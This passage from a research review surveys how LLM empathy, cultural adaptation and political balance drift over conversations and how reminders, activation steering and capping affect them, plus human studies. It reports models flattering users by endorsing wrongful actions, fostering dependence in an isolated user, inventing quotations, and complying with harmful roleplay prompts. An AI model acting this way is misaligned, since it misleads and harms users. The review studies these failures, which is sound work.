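Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 such conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, half with severe symptoms and half with moderate ones. They compared giving no reminder with giving one of two fixed reminders, either the whole persona description or a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona. They sent each reminder either on a schedule (after the second, fourth and sixth ratings) or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In the invented conversation, the fall from 27 to 22 would have triggered a reminder.

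They also tried tailored reminders. A separate model received the persona, the last four messages and a list of symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, then wrote a correction of two to four sentences. For the invented student, it might have written that the student should lose track of the story again.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
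| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline without stopping it. Sending reminders only after drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a schedule. With the same texts, it also typically took four or five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two sentences, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed the severe and moderate personas separately.

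The 87% figure covers only the rate of decline after the second rating, because no reminder could take effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with tailored reminders and by 19.9 without any, a decline about 61% smaller. A good part of the drift happened before the first reminder, so a developer might do better to start reminders earlier.

The measurement also favored tailored reminders. The model that wrote them received the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the researchers used the same judges and symptoms to measure success. The student may have improved mainly on the symptoms the questionnaire covers. A second questionnaire, or human judges who didn't know about the reminders, would show whether the portrayal improved more generally.

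Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply and then disappeared from the conversation. In conversations with scheduled reminders, scores fell by about 5 points on average from one rating to the next when no reminder came between them. When a reminder did come between them, scores fell by 0.6 points if it was the two-sentence text and rose by 0.8 if it was the whole persona. This comparison exaggerates the reminders' effect, because the intervals without reminders include the steep fall at the start.

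These results suggest that developers who want lasting empathy may do better to point out what the model's last few replies missed than to repeat "be empathetic". That is a guess, because nobody in this experiment needed comforting. Leins and colleagues also did not measure accuracy, and a reminder to be warmer could make a model more sycophantic.

### Losing a persona and losing a trait

A companion app might assign a model the persona of Rosa, a cheerful retired nurse. Early on, a user mentions that his brother has died. Forty messages later, he writes that he can't face the weekend. The model calls him "love", tells a funny story from the ward and suggests a film. A judge of persona fidelity would rate this reply highly, although it ignores his grief. If the model had dropped the persona but asked whether he used to spend weekends with his brother, the reply would have expressed a lot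 of empathy but scored low on persona fidelity.

The other two traits can also fail separately from the persona. An assistant might first draft a tactfully indirect message to the colleague in Thailand, then turn it into a blunt list of errors after the user asks three times for a shorter version. Or a user might spend an hour refining arguments for one healthcare policy and then ask for the best case against it. If the model is no longer even-handed, that case will be weaker than it would have been at the start.

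None of the studies in this section measures such changes, and the earlier tests of the three traits only partly address them. Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations stop after five user messages. *CCBENCH* tests whether a model adapts to a user's culture but not whether the adaptation lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI grade political replies to single prompts.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied long conversations on political topics, but between models rather than with people. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a position and the other opposing it. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started close to those of other models and gradually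 moved to a region of their own, whatever the topic. The same happened when both copies had neutral roles, so the assigned sides were not the cause.

When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A single reply may therefore poorly predict how a model writes by the twentieth turn. But the debates can't show whether a model would help two opposing users equally well, because each model argued for a side the researchers had chosen.

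Drift may also be worse in the conversations where empathy matters most. Ko and Geiping cite work on the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations, which found drift particularly in conversations with vulnerable users.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' method could be adapted to test all three traits. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each point. Researchers could instead add a pair of opposing healthcare requests, or a message from someone in distress, and compare the replies after 0, 50 and 100 rounds. The goal-oriented dialogues already include the message "I am feeling a little down, can you help?", but the researchers rated the replies only for how well they fitted a character. Rating them for empathy would be an easy first step, although each model answered that message only twice without a persona, which is too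 few to show a trend.

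## Steering through the model's internal activations

In Maiya and colleagues' tests, activation steering maintained a persona well in two models and poorly in a third. Results for empathy, culture and politics are just as uneven.

### Computing a direction and adding it

A language model processes text in a few dozen successive steps, called layers. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of several thousand numbers, h. To find a trait's direction, researchers average h at one layer over texts with the trait and over texts without it, then subtract:

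v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Whatever the two groups have in common, such as grammar or topic, should mostly cancel out. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers away from the trait. Suppose h had only two numbers, and its average was (3, 1) over sympathetic replies and (1, 1) over curt ones. Then v is (2, 0), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (1.5, 4) becomes (2.5, 4).

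The direction v captures every consistent difference between the two groups, so if the sympathetic examples are also longer, adding v may lengthen the replies. Researchers usually try many layers and keep one near the middle, because no later layers remain to process a change made in the last one.

They also have to choose α. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of steering toward emotional support, compared values of α by how positive and how fluent the text each produced was. Positivity is a poor guide to empathy, since a cheerful reply to a bereaved person would score well. Too large an α ruins the text. In one test from Jisun (2026), *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, a large α made Gemma-2-9B repeat itself so much that only 13% of the tokens in its replies were distinct.

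### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that they found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by comparing a model's activations when prompted to show each trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it. Adding a direction brought out the unwanted behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour.

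Persona vectors also helped predict the side effects of fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Chen and colleagues found that such training moves a model along the persona vectors. In principle, a developer who had trained a model on warm replies could check for sycophancy by measuring how far the training had moved it along the sycophancy vector. The check would depend on how well that vector isolates sycophancy. If the sycophantic examples used to derive it were also gushing, ordinary warmth would register as sycophancy.

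Some of these directions exist before a model becomes a chat assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took "evil" directions from a model at successive stages of pretraining, when it was only learning to predict text, and added them to the later chat model, Olmo-3-7B. Directions taken within the first 2 trillion tokens mostly had no significant effect. The effect peaked at 20 points on a judge's score for directions taken after 6 trillion tokens, then fell to 7 points for those taken at 13 trillion.

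### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that captures a chat model's whole default manner. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model discarded replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. The axis is the difference between two averages:

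axis = mean(h as the default assistant) − mean(h across the roles)

The consultant and reviewer personas fall toward the assistant's end of the axis, and the bard and ghost personas fall toward the other end. When the researchers pushed the models away from the assistant's end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen sometimes invented a birthplace and years of work experience for itself.

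Lu and colleagues then tracked each model's position on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.

The user's latest message explains much of this pattern. Its content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near its default, and coding conversations consist largely of such requests. Messages that disclosed distress, or pressed the model to describe its inner life, moved it away from its default. The models' position therefore seems to have depended more on the user's current topic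 than on gradual drift. In one conversation, a few practical questions brought Qwen back from the role of a criminal information broker.

A role's distance from the default assistant does not in itself make it harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The risk of moving away from the default is clearest in conversations where the model sounds warm. In one, a simulated user said they would never talk to anyone else again, and Qwen promised to be with them forever.

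To limit such movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a technique they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units of v. If the position is 12, it changes nothing. Unlike ordinary steering, which is applied to every reply, capping changes the activations only when they leave the model's normal range.

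Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen and Llama on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the three original models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of such prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 36%. The researchers chose this capping setting from many based on its scores on these tests, so it may do less well on new ones.

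In a replay of the conversation with the isolated user, the capped Qwen still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. This is promising for empathy without sycophancy, though it comes from a few case studies with simulated users.

### Pushing one trait and moving another

A push along one direction also moves the activations along every other direction that isn't at right angles to it. Take two directions of length 1, u for warmth and w for sycophancy, with a cosine of 0.4. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) For directions of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product u · w, so adding 5u changes the position along w by

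5u · w = 5 × 0.4 = 2

Adding 5 times the warmth direction u also moves the model 2 units along the sycophancy direction w, although the developer wanted only warmth. Steering with u − 0.4w avoids this, because (u − 0.4w) · w = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. But adding 5 times this corrected direction moves the model only 4.2 units along u instead of 5. If some of what makes replies warm also makes them agreeable, the correction removes part of the warmth.

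Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, measured how much the directions for Sharma and colleagues' three parts of expressed empathy overlap. They found each direction by comparing 100 support messages that showed that part with 100 that didn't, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The directions for emotional reactions and explorations were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The direction for interpretations pointed partly away from both, with cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 with emotional reactions and −0.45 to −0.53 with explorations.

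Pushing Llama toward explorations raised its exploration score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.23 and for interpretations by 0.06. Emotional reactions fell more even though their direction hardly overlaps with the one for explorations, so the cosine similarity between directions does not fully explain these losses. Ha and colleagues suggest that the added questions left less room for sympathy.

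The size of the gains depends on the grader. A push toward interpretations at twice that strength raised Mistral's score by 1.36 when a classifier trained on human ratings graded the replies, but by 0.15 when GPT-5-mini graded them. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies 1.75 out of 2, which left little room for improvement. Pushes of this strength also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

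Persona prompts seem to affect empathy through a different mechanism. They changed the models' empathy scores substantially, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations, measured by its squared size, lay within the space spanned by the three directions, compared with less than 0.1% for a random change. A developer who used these directions to correct an unsympathetic persona would therefore leave most of the persona's effect on the activations in place.

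Cultural values overlap too. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along the two axes of the map that Tao and colleagues used. They turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two answers. The dilemmas are an imperfect substitute for the survey, since among 65 Vietnamese respondents, survey answers significantly predicted dilemma choices for only six of the ten values.

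To measure how far the two axes move together, Dang and colleagues used an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.77 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.81 for Qwen-3-4B. At Gemma's ratio, steering that moved the model 1 point along the self-expression axis would typically also move it 0.77 points along the traditional–secular axis.

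Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so a country one standard deviation above average on one axis is typically about half a standard deviation above average on the other. That link looks weaker than the one in the models, though the comparison is rough because the ratio does not use standard deviations. The overlap would be a particular problem when steering toward a country that combines traditional values with self-expression, because pushing the model toward one could move it away from the other.

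Prompts and steering worked better together. Combining a detailed country profile with steering lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53. It also brought the models closer, on average, to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. Accuracy fell moderately on 1,000 questions from a multilingual knowledge test. Steering alone lowered it by 2 to 4 pp, and the combination lowered Gemma's by up to 8 pp. The detailed profile alone lowered Gemma's by nearly 5 pp, so steering was not the only cause of the drop.

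### Local knowledge that models do not use until asked

GPT-4o answers orange when someone asks it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers green when the question is about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. The paper tested seven models on questions with one local and one American option, such as which of two names is common here. Each question was given either in the local language alone or in English after a sentence like "I live in Turkey".

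Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was 35 points in Gemma2-9B and 22 points in the larger Gemma2-27B. A single local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish, greatly narrowed the gap, so users may sometimes signal the country without meaning to.

However, naming the country also made the models' stories more alike, and a judge model rated them more stereotypical. The researchers therefore tried to get the benefit of naming the country by changing activations instead. They took the average activation for questions that named the country, subtracted the average for the same questions without it, and added the result to Gemma2-9B's activations. The table gives the share of local answers.

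| Country | Country not named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model barely used its knowledge without a cue. Steering closed between a quarter and two-thirds of the gap between its scores with and without the cue. The steered stories were nearly as varied as those written without naming the country, and the judge found them less stereotypical than those written with the country named. No readers from these countries checked the judge's assessments.

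The direction generalised surprisingly well across topics and countries. A direction computed only from questions about names also worked on questions about cities, and an average of the other countries' directions raised Turkey's score to 68%. To check whether the direction did more than steer the model away from the American answer, Veselovsky and colleagues used questions whose options each came from a different culture, and the average direction still helped. The study did not test whether steering helps with much harder tasks than choosing a local name, such as wording criticism for a colleague in Thailand.

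### A partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a political direction in Llama-3.1-8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Subtracting the average activation for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican tweets gave a direction that ranked a pair of tweets, one from each party, correctly only 71.5% of the time. A direction from a classifier trained on the activations ranked them correctly 94.5% of the time, so Tam used that one for steering.

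The test used 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage, and when steered right, it completed it with "a nightmare for taxpayers", which it attributed to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for this or similar quotations, which appeared even at the weakest steering strength. The published examples don't include unsteered completions, so we can't tell from them how often the model invents quotations without steering.

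Tam calls the effects systematic and predictable, but some examples are hard to reconcile with that. Steering the model leftward made it condemn enlarging the Supreme Court, in words it attributed to Barack Obama, while steering it rightward made it argue that a larger court would be constitutional.

Removing the partisan direction did not reliably produce neutral text either. With it removed, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by claiming that the plan would be a step back for patients. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore it. The experiment also had no opposing requests like Anthropic's, so it doesn't show whether removing the direction would help a model serve both sides equally.

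Other researchers have steered political positions in several languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting models' leanings by changing the output of selected attention heads. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) converts directions from different languages into a shared form, and measures bias by distance from the centre of the Political Compass. But a steered model could also end up near the centre by ignoring the test's statements, like the smallest Gemma model in Debevc and colleagues' study.

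### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average improvement can hide failures. If subtracting a sycophancy direction makes 60 replies less sycophantic by 2 points each and 40 replies more sycophantic by 1 point each, the average improves by 0.8 points even though 40% of the replies got worse.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that such reversals are common. They tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the answer showing that behaviour rose as they steered more strongly. The effect varied widely between questions, and in several sets steering reduced this preference on almost half of them.

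The answer format caused some of this variation. For example, some directions worked better when the option expressing the trait was labelled "B", or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the directions, so balanced examples do not guarantee that a direction will be unaffected by the answer format.

When Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's instructions, the directions often still worked, but usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem because developers mainly steer to get behaviour that a model would not otherwise show. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so switching models may not help.

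These models are old, and choosing a letter is different from writing a reply, but the problem persists, and researchers are now trying to predict it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for its causes in activation patterns. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that steering is more reliable when examples with and without the trait form clearly separate groups. When each warm reply differs from its cold counterpart in much the same way, the average difference describes every pair, but when the differences vary widely, it may describe none of them.

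### Detecting a trait and controlling it

A direction that is easy to detect may still not give a developer much control. Jisun found directions for emotional resonance and for understanding in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and both were easy to detect. Adding the resonance direction raised a classifier's score for emotional reactions, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. The models' ordinary replies to emotional messages scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than their replies to neutral ones. The increases from steering were 26%, 8% and 4% of that difference, respectively, and tripling the strength in Gemma did not help.

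Adding the understanding direction changed the wording of the models' replies considerably but did not measurably change their scores for understanding. Jisun does not conclude that the steering failed, because the classifier that scored them may have been too crude to detect a difference. It could not reliably pick the more understanding reply in 16 pairs written to be equally warm, so the unchanged scores are weak evidence either way.

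A high detection score can overstate how well a direction detects empathy. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports a direction that perfectly separated empathetic texts from others, scoring 1.0 where chance is 0.5. But random directions varied so much on the same test that 1.0 was only about two standard deviations above their average.

Adding a direction and comparing its effect with that of random directions gives stronger evidence. Jisun's resonance direction raised the emotional score more than any of 12 random directions of the same size, in both Qwen and Llama. This is good evidence that adding the direction affects how those models write, but it doesn't show whether they rely on it when nobody steers them, or whether other directions would have the same effect. When Jisun computed a direction for understanding from the models' own replies instead of from texts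 they had read, its cosine with the text-based direction was only 0.13 to 0.20, so two reasonable procedures produced nearly unrelated directions.

Removing a direction tests whether a model relies on it. In Gemma, removing the understanding direction from every layer lowered the classifier's score for understanding, even after Jisun adjusted for reply length. GPT-4o's ratings of the replies also fell, but mostly because the replies were shorter. The other two models showed no comparable effect.

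Even a clear rise in the emotional score would be ambiguous, because replies could score higher by expressing more feeling without responding any better to the person. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare replies, but on practice pairs written to differ in warmth, they gave the expected answer only 23 times out of 42, which is close to chance. Their judgements therefore could not show whether people would notice the steering.

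## Studies with human judges and users

Jisun had only six volunteers, but other researchers have asked hundreds or thousands of people to judge chatbot replies, or measured how the replies affected them. Some compared differently steered versions of a model, and others compared a model's ordinary replies with human ones. Such studies are the best evidence of whether a reply seems empathetic or balanced, but weaker evidence that it helped, because people sometimes give higher ratings to replies that serve them worse.

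### Compassion as outsiders see it

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about happy experiences and five about painful ones, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. Participants in Canada and the United States read one GPT-4 reply and one human reply to an account, rated both for compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

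| Study | Human writers | Participants | Told who wrote each reply | AI compassion score | Human compassion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best 5 of 10 online recruits | 54 | None | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Best 5 of 10 online recruits | 197 | Half | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 5 crisis-line volunteers | 247 | Half | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 5 crisis-line volunteers | 58 | All | 3.91 | 3.41 |

In the third study, telling participants who had written the replies reduced the AI's lead by more than half, from 0.83 points to 0.38. Participants who were not told preferred the AI reply 74% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who were. The AI's lead was larger for painful accounts than for happy ones.

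The word "expert" in the title needs some qualification. The crisis-line volunteers had trained to support callers by phone, but here they wrote a single reply to an imaginary stranger whom they couldn't question. Raters found the online recruits' replies at least as compassionate as the volunteers'. The experiments therefore show that GPT-4 wrote better sympathetic notes than these ten people, but not that it would do better on a crisis line.

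### What changes when people know an AI wrote the reply

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the ratings came from the people receiving the replies rather than from outside raters. Participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and then received a reply. They felt more heard and understood after AI-written replies than after human ones, but an AI label lowered their ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that with accurate labels the two effects cancelled out, and participants felt about equally heard by people and by AI.

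Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of believing that a person wrote a reply. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Ratings fell when participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI. Believing that a person wrote the reply mattered mainly when the reply emphasised caring about the participant or sharing their feelings.

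Rubin, Arnon and colleagues had argued in 2024 that AI lacks these two parts of empathy. This limits steering, because better wording can't change who wrote a reply, and hiding the author would deceive the user. Labeling replies as AI-written probably does less harm to those steered toward what Sharma and colleagues call interpretations than to those steered toward emotional reactions.

Wenger and colleagues also let people choose whom to hear from. In their first study, 152 participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they drew a reply from a deck accurately marked "HUMAN" or "AI". Across four studies, the last of which used participants' own experiences, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the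 same paradox in the wider literature, where people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies. This complicates the argument that a chatbot's attention means little because it takes no effort, since people seem to infer effort partly from the text. However, participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so more of the AI ratings came from people who already liked AI.

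### How often models take the user's side

Sympathy for someone in a conflict can easily lead to taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selected because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another test used statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of them.

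These rates are hard to interpret. For the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between two verdicts, according to an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). A model choosing at random would have sided with about half the posters, so the 51% shows poor agreement with the forum but does not by itself show a bias toward flattery. The 47% is based only on replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, typically less than a quarter of the total. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

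The paper's headline claim is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure seems to be the average gap across the two sets above and general requests for advice, where the gap was 48 percentage points. If so, 49 is also a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit approval, but a reply can protect a user's self-image in less obvious ways. Suppose a user writes, "My sister ignores me because she's jealous. How do I make her stop?" A reply with five practical suggestions contains no praise, but it accepts without question that jealousy is the cause. The benchmark *ELEPHANT* compares eight models with people on two sets of advice requests. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, *ELEPHANT*'s dimensions are validation, indirectness, framing and moral, and the researchers checked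 its automatic scorers against human annotations.

*ELEPHANT* also reports that the preference datasets used to train chat models implicitly reward such behaviour. A developer who trains on raters' choices may therefore make a model more sycophantic without intending to.

### What approval does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out whether this matters. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the actions it described. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite.

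The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
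| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approving replies made people surer of themselves and less ready to apologise or change, and people liked these replies better. The effects were smaller but in the same direction when people discussed their own conflicts. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

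The study had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of this effect came from the model's approval. The comparison model told people they were wrong, which may have lowered their confidence as much as the approving model raised it. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

A second difficulty is that the live chats were about real conflicts in which nobody had judged who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. For the imagined conflicts, the forum had already decided that the author was in the wrong, so approval was at least questionable. Some participants in the live chats may have owed nobody an apology, and the disapproving model would have given them the worse advice. The live experiment shows that a system prompt can shift people's judgement of their own conduct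 by about a point, but it doesn't show which participants ended up with the more accurate view.

In the experiment that varied tone, the researchers wrote each reply twice with the same content, once in a neutral, machine-like style and once in the style of a close friend. The friendly style had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. The effect came from the verdict, so making a model colder would be a poor remedy for the harm. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth can raise error rates, because that training changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

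Participants rated replies more highly when they thought a person had written them, but approval influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. They often called the approving model "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

### Comfort in place of an answer

A reply can also fail users without flattering them, by offering reassurance in place of the help they asked for. Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. Their example is a user who has just lost their job, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and tells the user to file for unemployment today, work out monthly spending and check health insurance. A reply that displaces the goal tells the user to take time to process the news and lean on friends.

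To score a reply, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge the rest. The reply passes if the rest is still a complete answer, however warm the reply was, and counts as displaced if the rest has little or no substance.

The benchmark has 230 invented scenarios. In some, a fact such as an eligibility deadline rules out what the user wants to do. In others, the user faces such an obstacle and is also distressed. In a third group, the user expresses distress and asks only for sympathy, so a model fails if it gives advice. The table shows how often seven of the 18 models failed.

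| Model | Obstacle only | Obstacle and distress | Wants sympathy, gets advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 20.0% | 41.9% |

The newer commercial models now rarely offer comfort in place of an answer, but some still give advice to people who only want to talk. The sympathy group has only 35 scenarios, so 5.7% is two replies. A developer who steers a model only toward more practical help could make this unwanted advice more common.

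Goal displacement and sycophancy also seem to be separate problems. In a further test, Ariel and Laban added social pressure to users' messages. Sycophancy rose by 66 percentage points on simple tasks and 49 on complex ones, while displacement rose by only 2.5 and 0. Human raters also scored 80 replies to complex tasks without social pressure. They judged 28 sycophantic and six displaced, including three that were both. Six displaced replies are too few to establish that the two failures are unrelated, but some replies were sycophantic and still gave a usable answer.

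Across 15 models, those that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of replies, showed less displacement (correlation −0.71). This complicates the idea that users prefer replies that serve them badly. People may like being told they were right but still dislike getting no answer. However, the correlation could arise because more capable models are better at everything, and GPT-4o ranked high despite its failures.

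Preference training also helped in this case. In one open model family, OLMo-2, the failure rate for messages with both an obstacle and distress was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 13.8% after DPO. Raters' choices can evidently teach a model to be useful as well as to flatter. Two judge models produced these scores, and they agreed only moderately with outside human raters on displacement.

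For the main results, Ariel and Laban scored all the replies without knowing which model had written them. Two outside raters scored 191 of the replies and mostly agreed with their scores. But none of the raters had experienced the problems in the test, such as losing a job or missing a deadline, and the researchers had written both the problems and the goals. The test also doesn't check whether the advice is right, so a reply that confidently gives wrong instructions could pass.

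### Neutrality as users see it

Political slant depends even more on who is judging. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare replies from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to their abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Participants saw the replies in pairs without the models' names and made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each. Harrison reports that they saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

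The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. The replies became more ambivalent, and people saw them as more neutral. This change in perceived slant was particularly clear among Republicans, who had distrusted the models most and who also became modestly more interested in using them.

Whether the prompt improved the replies depends on the question. Most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, where ambivalence may be what a user needs. On a question with a settled answer, the same prompt could produce false balance, and people who rate only slant might reward it. A reader who rejects the evidence on climate change could see an accurate summary as partisan and a vague one as fair. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging a model's political content.

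A reply may also seem neutral because it leaves out what people on each side care about. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues use raters with differing views to test whether a reply represents them. Their OvertonScore measures how much of the range of viewpoints a model's replies include.

Suppose some residents want more car-free streets, some want more but with exemptions, and some want no change. A reply that makes a serious case for each position might satisfy all three groups, for a coverage of 3 out of 3. A reply that recommends a cautious compromise might satisfy only the group that wants exemptions and score 1 out of 3, even though it sounds more moderate.

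*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate models, reports a moderate negative correlation between the OvertonScore and political neutrality, meaning that more neutral models tended to represent fewer viewpoints. This is a good reason to test pluralism and centrism separately, though it is weaker than the proof the paper takes it to be that the two are different. A developer who used a neutrality prompt to reduce perceived slant could make some people feel less represented, and neither measure tests factual accuracy.

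### Speaking as a group and speaking to its members

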